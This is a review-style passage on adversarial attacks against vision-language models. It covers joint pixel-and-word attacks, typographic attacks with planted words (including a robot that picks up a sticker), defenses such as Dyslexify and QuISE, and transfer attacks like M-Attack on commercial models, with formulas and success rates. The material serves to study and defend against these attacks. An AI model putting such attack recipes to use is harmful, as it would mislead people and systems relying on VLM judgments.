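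In image-to-text retrieval, a model searches a large set of captions for one that fits a photograph. Text-to-image retrieval starts with a caption and searches for a matching image. In both tasks, as in visual entailment, the text is a claim to check against the image.

### What one changed word adds

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues compared attacks on the image, the text and both, using ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP. TCL has the same architecture as ALBEF but different training objectives. One CLIP version uses a vision transformer as its image encoder, and the other uses an older convolutional network.

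The attacker could change each pixel by up to 2/255, using 10 steps of PGD, and could replace one word. The attacker chose the replacement with BERT-Attack, in which a language model generates up to ten words that fit the sentence. The attack keeps the word that moves the attacked model's text features furthest from the originals.

The image attack also targeted features rather than the final ranking. ALBEF's encoders output a summary vector plus one vector for each image patch or word. The team attacked either the summary vector alone or all the vectors, using the output of the separate encoders or the fusion encoder. The table gives the success rates for ALBEF's top-ranked caption on Flickr30K, a set of photographs with five captions each.

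| Features attacked | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders, summary vector | 10.1% | 48.7% | 64.8% |
| Separate encoders, all vectors | 7.3% | 59.2% | 66.4% |
| Fusion encoder, summary vector | 13.7% | 20.5% | 35.9% |
| Fusion encoder, all vectors | 7.7% | 60.0% | 65.7% |

In the second row, the image-only attack, which left the text clean, succeeded 89% as often as the joint attack, a gap of only 7.2 percentage points. The gap was about 15 to 16 points when the attack targeted the summary vector, but the image attack was also weaker there. A large gap can therefore reflect a poor attack on the image rather than protection from the clean text.

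Results on other data and models were similar. On COCO, attacks on all the vectors from ALBEF's separate encoders succeeded in 58.4% of cases when they changed only the image and 65.0% when they changed both the image and the text. On Flickr30K, attacking both raised the success rate from 56.2% to 64.0% for CLIP with a vision transformer and from 63.3% to 70.5% for the convolutional version.

### Tasks where the text matters more

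Changing a word did more damage in visual entailment than in retrieval. The next table compares the tasks when the attack targets all the vectors from the fusion encoder. In visual grounding, the model must find the region of a picture that a phrase describes.

| Model and task | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, image-to-text retrieval | 7.7% | 60.0% | 65.7% |
| ALBEF, visual entailment | 33.2% | 42.3% | 52.7% |
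| TCL, visual entailment | 37.2% | 32.9% | 49.9% |
| ALBEF, visual grounding | 9.8% | 16.0% | 19.2% |

For TCL, replacing one word in the statement worked better than changing the whole image. Attacking the text also worked better in ALBEF's grounding test when the attack targeted the summary vectors of the separate encoders, succeeding 10.5% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the image. In *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models*, Guan, Ding and colleagues (2024) used joint attacks on question answering and spatial reasoning. They also concluded that text strongly influences how these models combine their inputs, and that models with more complex fusion designs seemed to rely more on the text than on the image.

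However, some of the text attack's success may not reflect errors by the model. BERT-Attack looks for replacement words that fit the sentence, but these can change its meaning. If "two sheep" becomes "two goats", "contradiction" is the right answer. The team tested only pairs whose correct label was "entailment", so any replacement that made the statement false would count as a successful attack. In grounding, a changed word can similarly make the phrase describe a different object.

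The text also looked more important than it was because the image attack targeted features. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the entailment verdict end to end, with the same budget, changing only the image succeeded in 77.3% of cases for ALBEF and 72.5% for TCL. Their best joint attack reached 79.3% and 76.4%, so keeping the text clean lowered the success rate by only 2 to 4 points. In this test, switching to an end-to-end attack made far more difference than changing a word.

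### Why two changes can cancel

Changing both inputs does not always help the attacker. In one example, an image attack fooled ALBEF on its own but failed when combined with a text attack that was computed separately. When the target was the entailment verdict, joint attacks whose two parts were computed separately succeeded in 70.6% of cases for ALBEF and 66.5% for TCL, about 6 points less than attacks on the image alone.

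This happens because each change moves the fused features in some direction, and the two movements add as vectors. Suppose the image change moves the features by 4 and the text change moves them by 3. If both movements are in the same direction, the features move by 7 in total. If the movements are at right angles, the total is 5, and if they are in opposite directions, it is only 1, less than either change alone. When the team computed the two changes separately, the angle between them ranged from 0 to 180 degrees.

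Co-Attack, the team's joint method, avoids this by choosing the word first and then fitting the image to it. It starts with the text because a word is either replaced or not, which makes it hard to adjust gradually, whereas pixels can change in small steps. For a model with a fusion encoder F, the image attack solves:

maximize L(F(I′, T′), F(I, T′)) + 3 · L(F(I′, T′), F(I, T))

Here I and T are the original image and text, I′ and T′ are the changed versions, and L measures how much two sets of features differ. The first term rewards pixel changes that add to the effect of the new word. The second rewards moving the features away from those of the original pair, so an image change that undid the effect of the word would score badly. With Co-Attack, most of the angles were below 90 degrees.

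CLIP has no fused features, so its image and caption have separate vectors that start out close together. If both move the same way, they stay close and still match. Co-Attack therefore pushes them apart:

maximize L(f(I′), f(I)) + 3 · L(f(I′), g(T′))

where f is the image encoder and g is the text encoder. On Flickr30K, this raised the joint attack's success rate from 64.0% to 73.8% for CLIP with a vision transformer, and its ALBEF counterpart raised the rate from 65.7% to 70.6%. Coordination was not always better, since on COCO the rate for ALBEF's top caption fell slightly, from 60.5% to 58.8%.

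The image-only attack reached only 56.2% on CLIP. Co-Attack, which did better, changes a word and also pushes the image away from the caption. An attacker could push the image away without changing any text, so the improvement alone doesn't show that clean text protects CLIP well.

In *Set-level Guidance Attack*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of Co-Attack's image and text changes by running it with only the image changed. Their success rates are higher than those in the original Co-Attack paper, so the figures are comparable only within their study. On CLIP with a vision transformer, the older image-only attack succeeded in 70.9% of cases and the image-only version of Co-Attack in 87.7%. Adding the changed word raised this to 93.3%, so most of the improvement over the older attack came from a better image attack. On ALBEF, the word added even less, with the rate rising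 from 75.5% to 77.2%.

### Searching for a combination that works

Co-Attack computes one changed text and one changed image. Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *VLATTACK*, instead try many combinations. Their attacker has the weights of a public model and wants to fool a version that someone else has fine-tuned for a particular task. The attacker cannot see the fine-tuned weights but can submit inputs and observe the answers. The attack has three stages:

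1. **Image.** PGD changes the image for 20 steps so that its features differ from the originals in every block of the public model's encoders. The attacker submits the result with the original text and stops if the answer changes.
2. **Text.** If the image attack fails, the attacker submits the original image with different versions of the text, each with one word replaced. A separate language model filters out versions whose meaning seems too different.
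3. **Cross-search.** If no text version works either, the attacker ranks them by how close they are in meaning to the original and pairs the closest with the attacked image. If that pair fails, PGD adjusts the image to suit the new text and the attacker tries again, then moves on to the next version.

The table gives some of the results at a budget of 16/255. In visual reasoning, the model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs.

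| Model and task | Text only | Image only | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, question answering | 17.2% | 65.2% | 78.1% |
| BLIP, question answering | 21.0% | 25.0% | 48.8% |
| OFA, question answering | 10.2% | 54.1% | 78.8% |
| BLIP, visual reasoning | 33.1% | 27.2% | 52.7% |
| OFA, visual entailment | 10.5% | 29.2% | 41.8% |

These gaps are much larger than most of those for Co-Attack, but the last column counts a success at any stage, including stages where the attacker changed only one input. For BLIP's question answering, the text-only and image-only rates add up to 46.1%, so nearly all of the 48.8% could be cases where one change was enough. For OFA's question answering, the two rates add up to only 64.3%, so the cross-search must account for at least 14 points. But the attacker gained repeated feedback from the target model as well as the ability to change the text, so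 an image-only attacker with the same number of attempts might also have done better.

An attack can also change an answer without making it wrong. Yin and colleagues showed crowd workers the original image and question with the answer ViLT gave after the attack. The workers judged 44% of 650 answers definitely wrong and 47% definitely correct, although the attack's measured success rate was 78.1%. The best earlier image-only attack had a success rate of 50.4%, and the workers judged 28% of its answers definitely wrong.

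### Many captions and transfer to other models

The retrieval attacks so far were white-box attacks. Clean text makes a larger difference against transfer attacks.

Lu and colleagues found that these attacks often failed on a second model because the image still matched one of its other captions. They took images that no longer matched any of their captions in ALBEF after Co-Attack and tested them on TCL. In 50.5% of cases, the image matched a caption that the attacker had not used to compute the change. The attack had exploited how ALBEF represents a single caption, so another model could still match the image to a different description of the same scene.

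The set-level guidance attack uses about five captions for each image. It first changes one word in every caption to move the caption away from the original photograph. It then changes the image to move its features away from all the altered captions, at five image sizes from half to one and a half times the original. Finally, it chooses the one-word change in the caption again to suit the attacked image. In TCL, the share of images that matched another caption fell to 28.9%.

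The table shows how often an attack computed on ALBEF changed the top-ranked caption, with a budget of 2/255 and one word.

| Model under attack | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF (white-box) | 13.0% | 90.8% | 97.2% |
| TCL | 12.6% | 21.2% | 45.4% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 27.2% | 10.9% | 33.4% |
| CLIP, convolutional network | 28.0% | 12.5% | 34.9% |

Against CLIP with a vision transformer, keeping the text clean reduced the attacker's success rate from 33.4% to 10.9%, mainly because it removed the stronger of the two attacks. A changed word is still changed when the text is given to another model, but a pixel pattern computed on ALBEF may have little effect on CLIP. The team also had to shrink the images to fit CLIP's input size, which may have blurred the pattern. The image attack had done little damage, so clean text could lower the success rate without repairing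 the image features.

Against TCL, the joint attack's success rate was higher than the image-only and text-only rates combined, which shows that the two changes reinforced each other. TCL has the same architecture as ALBEF, so image and text changes designed to work together against one model are more likely to do so against the other.

More recent attacks transfer much better. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, argue that an attack often exploits peculiarities of the model on which the attacker computes it. To estimate these peculiarities, their method, DeBias-Attack, also attacks an almost meaningless image, the average of all the photographs in the dataset plus a little noise. With so little content to attack, the resulting gradient mostly reflects the model itself. If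 m is the gradient for the real image and r is the one from this reference attack, the corrected direction is:

d = m − 0.9 · c · r, with c = max(m·r, 0) / ‖r‖²

The formula removes 90% of the part of m that points the same way as r. If m has no such part, c is 0 and m stays the same. The attack adds d to the gradient of the current image and takes a PGD step.

With an image budget of 8/255 and one changed word, the attack computed on ALBEF succeeded against CLIP with a vision transformer in 70.1% of cases on Flickr30K, compared with 37.1% for set-level guidance. Without the correction, the rate was 56.9%. Ordinary image-only PGD succeeded in 11.0% of cases, and changing only a word succeeded in 29.6%. Removing the image change weakened the attack more than removing the text change on ALBEF and TCL, while the two contributed more equally on CLIP.

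The attacked images were also harmful without the changed captions. Yu and colleagues gave them to a captioning model, which receives no caption as input, and its CIDEr score fell from 133.3 to 56.3. However, *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a universal perturbation that harms retrieval may not disrupt captioning, because retrieval depends on overall similarity and captioning on finer details.

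Yu and colleagues also tried to clean the attacked text with a grammar checker. This lowered the attack's success rate by 3.0 points for CLIP with a vision transformer and by less than 0.1 for ALBEF, but raised it by 3.2 for TCL. The result is weak evidence about truly clean text, because a grammar checker isn't designed to undo grammatical replacements.

### What the gap measures

A small gap between image-only and joint attacks may mean only that the text attack was weak. A one-word change and a 2/255 pixel change are both hard to notice, but they are not necessarily equally powerful. If a caption has 12 words and the language model proposes ten replacements for each, the attacker can choose from at most 120 captions with one word changed. ALBEF's input image has 384 by 384 pixels and therefore 442,368 brightness values. With a budget of 2/255, most of these can take any of five levels,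 so the number of possible images is about 5 to the power of 442,368. The attacker can also use gradients to guide the search through these images.

Giving the attacker more freedom with the text would not solve the problem. An attacker who could rewrite the whole caption could make it describe something else, and retrieval would fail even with the original photograph. The gap would be large, but only because the correct caption was gone.

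Text-only accuracy is a better guide. The Flickr30K test has 1,000 photographs and 5,000 captions, five of which are correct for any given photograph. The captions alone contain practically no evidence about which are correct, so a model that ranked them without seeing the image would put a correct one first about 0.1% of the time. ALBEF still ranked a correct caption first in about 9% of cases under the image-only version of set-level guidance, because some image evidence survived the attack.

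In the entailment test, by contrast, every correct answer was "entailment". A model that always gave this answer would resist every attack without using the image or the text, so a low attack success rate could reflect a bias toward that label.

The design of CLIP also limits how much clean text can protect it. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.32 with its own caption and 0.26 with the closest wrong one. An image attack changes these to 0.28 and 0.27, so the right caption still ranks first. If the attacker also replaces a word in the right caption and lowers its similarity to 0.25, the wrong caption ranks first. Clean text prevents the second drop but doesn't reverse the first. With a slightly larger pixel budget, an attacker could make the wrong caption rank first by changing only the image.

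ALBEF's fusion encoder could in principle give more protection, since it uses the words to determine how much weight each part of the image receives, but the evidence that this helps is weak. Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference in robustness between ALBEF and the CLIP version with the same type of image encoder. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the image-only version of Co-Attack succeeded less often on ALBEF than on CLIP (75.5% against 87.7%), but the two models also differ in their training and image size. In retrieval, an attack can also keep the correct caption off ALBEF's shortlist, so the fusion encoder never processes that caption with the image.

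## Typographic attacks: misleading words inside the image

An attacker can fool a VLM by writing misleading words on a sticky note and putting it on an object. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, trace this kind of attack to Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, who attached handwritten labels to objects in 2021 and found that CLIP classified each object as whatever was written on its label. A typographic attack needs no gradients, and the same words often work on many models. The prompt is still clean, but the image now contains text too.

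Unlike a pixel attack, a typographic attack leaves the evidence for the right answer in the picture. Placing a note with the word "taxi" beside a clock, for example, leaves the clock intact. Under the additive rule, suppose the clock contributes +4 to the correct answer and the note −5, for a total of −1. A prompt that halved the weight of the note would raise the total to +1.5. A prompt can help much less against an attack that reverses the evidence from the object itself.

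### Why a written word can outweigh an object

A caption for a picture of a shop often repeats the words on the shop's sign, so training on captioned pictures probably rewarded CLIP's image encoder for giving a written word and the thing it names similar features. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau described this similarity in 2022 as an entanglement of written and visual concepts.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found where the written word enters CLIP's summary of an image. They trained two simple classifiers on the summary vector at each layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half. By the last layer, the classifier identified the word more than 99% of the time. A few attention heads, which direct much of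 their attention to patches containing text, carried most of the information about the word. When the team reduced these heads' attention to the image patches, the attacks became less effective.

The meaning of the planted word affects accuracy much more than its appearance. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) edited the planted text in 600 attacked images and tested two VLMs on the edited images. Average accuracy was 88.9% without the planted text and 57.1% with it. Blurring, rotating, shrinking or otherwise restyling the text raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while deleting it or changing its meaning raised it to 86.6%. Meaning and appearance are harder to separate inside the models. *Textural or Textual* (Wang and Ma, 2025) compared words that look alike with words that mean the same, and found that representations of spelling and meaning compete in the early layers.

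### How often the attacks succeed

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes in which a handwritten note with an unrelated word sits next to an object. The set covers 660 objects and 206 words. For comparison, the team made one version of the photos with the writing painted over and another with digital text in its place.

Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, so guessing would score 50%. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the digital text lowered it by 36. The table includes two of these models and six that generate text.

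| Model | Writing painted over | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

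The CLIP model in the first row did worse than guessing, yet both LLaVA models use it as their vision encoder. LLaVA-1.6-34B chose the right object in 85% of cases, so the encoder's output must still contain good evidence about the object, and the larger language model made better use of it. But size did not guarantee robustness, since Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored only 71.0%.

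Among the CLIP-type models, size made no noticeable difference, but training data did. Models with the same ViT-B/16 architecture scored between 68% and 92% on the handwritten notes, depending on their training data. Westerhoff and colleagues also built a version of LLaVA-1.5 around an encoder that had scored 74.8% on its own. This version scored 45.5%, while the original LLaVA-1.5 scored 54.7%. This was a single small experiment without tuning, but it suggests that an encoder's robustness doesn't automatically carry over to the VLM built on it.

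The words in SCAM are unrelated to the objects, which makes them fairly weak attacks. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, chose words by their CLIP similarity to the image and raised the success rate against CLIP by 21% over randomly chosen words. The words also worked against InstructBLIP. In *SceneTAP* (2024), Cao, Xing and colleagues used a language model to plan both the wording and a natural-looking place for it in the scene, and their attacks also worked in physical environments. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) has a VLM write the misleading text.

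Lu, Yin and Huang tested four VLMs on all three kinds of attack. The table shows their accuracy on the attacked images.

| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | Self-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |

The three sets contain different pictures and questions, so the attacks don't explain all of the difference in results. Still, a high score on SCAM doesn't guarantee that a model will resist an attacker who chooses the words more carefully.

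### A robot that picks up the sticker

Iranmanesh and Liu tested what happens when a robot acts on such an error. The user names an object, and the robot has to find it in a simulated home, pick it up and carry it to a given place. A detector outlines the objects in view, and CLIP compares the image of each one with the name of the requested object. If the similarity is above 0.28, the robot marks that object's location as the target on a stored 3D map.

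The attacker puts a sticker bearing the object's name on a surface closer to the robot's starting point than the real object. The user's clean instruction offers no protection because the sticker names the same object. The requested objects had similarity scores of 0.28 to 0.30, and other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25. A sticker with the right word can score as high as the real object, so a threshold high enough to reject the sticker would make the robot miss the object too.

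Without an attack, the robot carried the right object to its destination in only 59 of 1,199 trials, and in 49 of these it then failed to put the object down correctly. Iranmanesh and Liu repeated these 59 trials with the sticker, and the robot took the wrong thing in 40 of them (68%). It picked up the sticker 37 times and a knife in front of the sticker three times. In the other 19 trials, the viewing angle or an obstruction made the sticker too hard to read to trigger the error.

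The researchers measured this success rate on a system they had modified. The original robot relies on the detector alone, which they consider immune to written words, and they added CLIP to represent other robots that use it. They suggest checking the object again just before the robot grasps it, which could catch errors stored in the map. But in most of the successful attacks the sticker was still there, so a second check with CLIP might well produce the same error.

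### What the prompt can do

The simplest defense is to warn the model about the attack. When Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their question, the models remained about as vulnerable as before.

Giving the model a specific task can work better. Lu, Yin and Huang tested a prompt that tells the model to inspect the image for suspicious text or logos, then use what it finds to answer the question. On SCAM's handwritten notes, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 89.4% for InternVL3.5 and from 89.7% to 96.6% for Qwen2.5-VL, but fell from 92.9% to 86.9% for LLaVA-OneVision. Against the self-generated text, the prompt added only 2 to 6 points for the three open models and lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 4 points. Across all the attacks, it corrected 19% to 29% of the errors caused by the planted text but turned 2% to 13% of correct answers into wrong ones.

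Listing the possible answers doesn't help much if the attacker's word is on the list. SCAM's question offers only the object and the planted word, and many models still choose the planted word. A list without that word would rule out that answer, but an operator can only write one if the right answer is known to be among a few options and the attacker doesn't know the options.

The question itself gives some protection, because it influences which words in the image matter. Lu, Yin and Huang replaced the planted words in 1,810 attacked images with either possible answers to the question or off-topic words, some of each fitting the picture and some not. Off-topic words did little harm, whether or not they fitted the picture. Accuracy was 10 to 12 points lower with possible answers that didn't fit the picture than with those that did.

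So the question makes the model less likely to follow off-topic words in the image, but not false words that fit the topic. If a user asks for the color of a cloth, the word "Tuesday" will probably have little effect, but "green" could change the answer. An attacker who can guess the question can write a wrong answer of the right type. This is much easier than designing a pixel attack for an unknown question, and a sticker can hold several words.

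CLIP does not take instructions, but a defender can change its candidate labels. Azuma and Matsui's *Defense-Prefix* (2023) learns an artificial word to put before every class name and leaves the image encoder unchanged. When Hufe and colleagues trained the prefix for CLIP ViT-L, accuracy on three sets of real typographic attacks rose by 8, 10 and 32 points. However, the prefix has to be trained on attacked images, and it lowered accuracy on a test of aircraft models by 3.4 points.

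A prompt might work better if it reached the vision encoder. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes an instruction along with the pixels, so it can represent either the object or the written word in the same picture. Ordinary models scored 48.3% on ImageNet photographs with a misleading word in the middle. An instruction to ignore text made the new encoder more robust.

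Even a precise instruction can fail to make a current model read the right words in an image. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six closed models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on images with two phrases in the same place, one drawn with sharp outlines and the other with soft shading. People read the shaded phrase correctly in 96.3% of the images. No model did so in more than 1%, even when the prompt explained how the two phrases differed and told the model to ignore the outlines.

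When the researchers shrank the images until the outlines disappeared, the models read the shaded phrase in 94% to 100% of cases. So the models could read shaded lettering, but the prompt couldn't make them do so while the sharper text was present. This was a reading test, not an attack on object recognition, but it suggests that a prompt has limited control over which visual details a model uses. It also suggests that an uploader could write a message that people can read and an automated moderator can't.

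### Tasks that require reading

VLMs can't simply ignore all text in images, because a driving system has to read road signs, and people use VLMs for documents, menus and labels. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, built RIO-Bench to measure how well models read text and how well they ignore it, using the same photographs. Each photograph comes with a question about an object and a question about its text, and the team tested both questions with and without a misleading word added to the image.

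For the object questions, the added word is one of the wrong answers in a four-option list. For the text questions, a language model writes a phrase that contradicts the real text, such as "Go" for a sign that says "Stop". The team places this phrase away from the text the tested model has to read. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Defense | Object questions, word added | Text questions, original image | Text questions, phrase added |
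|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 71.4 | 46.1 | 42.1 |
| Training on attacked object questions | 98.1 | 30.3 | 22.6 |
| Training on both kinds of attacked question | 97.9 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

The step-by-step prompt comes from *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) and was written for object recognition. It made the 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse on every measure in the table. With the 13-billion-parameter version, it raised accuracy on the attacked object questions from 68.3% to 78.7% but lowered the score on ordinary text questions from 54.5 to 50.5.

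Training only on questions about objects in attacked images taught the model to ignore text in images almost all the time. The larger version's score on ordinary questions about text fell from 54.5 to 15.3. Training on both kinds of question avoided this loss, although the model could use only the question to determine whether to read the text in the image. Clean text is useful here even though it contains no evidence about the answer, but the model had to learn to use it that way.

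The near-perfect object scores may be too optimistic. After training on both kinds of question, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 98.6% when the added word was closely related to the right answer and 97.4% when there was no added word. The model may have learned a shortcut. In this test, an option that appears as an added word in the picture is always wrong, so the model can use the attack to rule that option out. Tests in which the added word is sometimes correct would show whether the model identifies the object itself.

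### Switching off the heads that carry words

Dyslexify removes CLIP's sensitivity to written words without retraining it. Hufe and colleagues first measured how much attention each head pays to text. For an image x, let A_t(x) be the attention that the head gives to patch t when it updates the summary vector. The head's score is:

T = Σ_x [ Σ_{t in text} A_t(x) / Σ_{all t} A_t(x) ]

If a head gives 0.4 of its attention to the patches, including 0.3 to those with text, that image adds 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 to the head's score. The method tests heads in order from the highest score, switching off each one's contribution to the summary vector and keeping the change if it improves accuracy on attacked images. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by 1 percentage point, or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement. In the smallest model, it switched off the contributions of only 8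 of 144 heads.

The next table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 photographs with a misleading word added. It also includes a simpler defense that finds text with a standard text detector and blurs it. The last column shows how well the models could identify a written word from a short list.

| CLIP model | No defense | Dyslexify | Blurred text | Word reading, before and after Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
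| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

The largest gain was 22.06 points, for ViT-G, and no model lost as much as 1 point on ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs. However, reading ability fell by 12 to 31 points. Blurring worked better for every model, but it has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify adds no computation once the heads are turned off.

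The trade is worthwhile when the words in the image are irrelevant to the task. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP model that classifies skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, misleading text cut its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it back to 81.4%.

The team did not test adaptive attacks, arguing that an attacker can't optimize written words with gradients. But an attacker can try many words without gradients and keep the ones that work, and Wang, Zhao and Larson's results show that careful word choice makes a considerable difference. Running this search against the protected model would be a fairer test.

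Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, look for the responsible heads in a different way. A head can attend to a patch without taking much information from it, so they measure attention and content together. They draw random directions u in the space of a head's output, on the theory that some will line up with a concept such as written text. For each patch j, they calculate:

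A_j · (V_j(u) − F(u))

A_j is the attention on the patch, V_j(u) is how strongly the patch's content points in direction u, and F(u) is the attention-weighted average over all patches. With A_j = 0.2, V_j = 5 and F = 1, the value is 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8. A head gets a high score if its high values fall mainly on patches with text, and the method suppresses heads with unusually high scores compared with others in their layer. Finding these heads takes 1,280 images and less than a minute.

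Averaged over five CLIP models and four sets of attacks, accuracy was 6.1 points higher than with Dyslexify when both methods used the same small amount of data. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs was almost the same, at 81.0% against 81.3%.

The gains nearly disappeared in complete VLMs. On RIO-Bench's attacked object questions, the method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 70.1% to 71.7% and Gemma3-12B's from 48.2% to 49.8%, while InternVL3.5-14B stayed at 53.1%. Hufe and colleagues had anticipated a similar problem for Dyslexify, because it protects only the summary vector and models such as LLaVA also use the vectors of individual patches. That can't fully explain these results, because Liu, Ye and colleagues switched off the heads for all patches. They examined only the last fifth of the encoder's layers, and the language model may recognize the words using information from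 earlier layers or other heads.

### Using the question to edit the image

QuISE leaves the model unchanged and edits the image, using the question to decide which text to replace. It also works on closed models, because it needs only their answers. Lu, Yin and Huang's procedure has four steps:

1. The VLM lists the text in the image, and a separate text detector finds its position.
2. Given the question, the VLM selects the pieces of text that could influence its answer. If there are none, it answers from the original image.
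3. The system makes two copies of the image and replaces the selected text with a different word in each. Both words must be irrelevant to the question and the picture.
4. The VLM answers the question for both copies. If the two answers agree, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns the answer for the original image.

Suppose the note beside the clock says "taxi", and the two replacements are "theory" and "custom". If asked what object is in the picture, the model should answer "clock" both times, and QuISE accepts that answer. If asked what the note says, the model should answer "theory" and then "custom". Because these answers differ, QuISE goes back to the original image and returns "taxi", which is the correct answer to this question.

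The table shows accuracy over 8,558 attacked images from SCAM, SceneTAP and the self-generated set.

| Model | No defense | Inspection prompt | QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 73.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 45.2% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 85.8% |

QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that the attacks caused and made about 1% or less of the correct answers wrong. On 9,006 predictions for ordinary photographs that required no reading, it made no correct answers wrong.

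QuISE still lowers scores on questions that require reading. With it, Qwen2.5-VL kept 80.5% of its original score on two text-reading tests. It would have kept 40.5% with only one edited copy, so most of the protection for reading comes from comparing the answers from two copies. The comparison fails when both copies lead to the same wrong answer, which could happen if the model picks up another word in the picture after the relevant one is removed. QuISE also needs several extra calls to the model for each question, plus separate programs to find, erase and redraw the text.

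QuISE's fallback is also a potential weakness. When QuISE can't locate the text or the two answers differ, it returns the model's answer to the original image, which may contain the attack. An adaptive attacker could therefore try to write words that the VLM can read but the text detector misses. The experiments did not include such an attacker.

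## Transfer tests on commercial models and on driving and robot systems

Unlike typographic attacks, pixel attacks usually require a model's weights. The weights of GPT, Claude and Gemini are secret, so researchers test these models mainly with transfer attacks. A finished product may also give its model long instructions that the attacker can't read. If this hidden text protected the model, attacks computed without it should usually fail.

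Early ones did. Newer attacks succeed much more often, although their designers have done nothing to overcome the prompt.

### Moving one image toward another

Most transfer attacks on commercial models start with two unrelated pictures, a source and a target. The attacker changes the source slightly until several open vision encoders, called surrogates, represent it much as they represent the target. If the attack transfers, a commercial model asked to describe the source will describe the target instead. With x as the source, x′ as the target and f₁ to f_m as the surrogates, the attacker solves:

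maximize (1/m) · Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(x + δ), fⱼ(x′) ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The user's prompt appears nowhere in this formula, so these are encoder-only attacks.

AttackVLM, a 2023 method, can target either the features of a caption or the features of a picture generated from that caption. Targeting the picture worked better. But in tests by Huang, Luo and colleagues at ByteDance (*Text-Guided Gradient Refinement*, AAAI 2026), AttackVLM succeeded against GPT-4o at most 6% of the time. AnyAttack, which uses large-scale pretraining to turn target images into perturbations, reached 42%.

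Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined why such attacks failed. The noise was spread almost uniformly over the image and had little recognizable content. Commercial models often detected something odd and gave vague descriptions such as "blurry" or "abstract". Among failed attacks on Gemini 2.0, 45% to 76% of the answers were vague, depending on the method.

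The team's method, M-Attack, takes a random crop covering at least half of the source image at each step and enlarges it to full size. It then adjusts the noise to move the crop's features toward those of the target. Because every crop has to resemble the target, the noise acquires recognizable details. Matching the whole images instead gave the highest similarity on the surrogate encoders but the worst transfer, which suggests that the noise had overfit to those encoders. M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

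Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that M-Attack wastes much of its effort. Two successive crops may overlap heavily and still give gradients that are almost at right angles. Vision transformers cut an image into a fixed grid of patches, so a small shift changes which pixels each patch contains. The improved version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of K = 10 crops per step. If σ² is the variance of one crop's gradient and ρ is the average correlation between the crops' deviations from the mean, then:

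variance of the average ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ · σ²

If the correlation is 0.1, using ten crops lowers the bound to 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19, or 19% of the variance of a single crop. M-Attack-V2 also adds two pictures similar to the target and uses surrogate models with different patch sizes.

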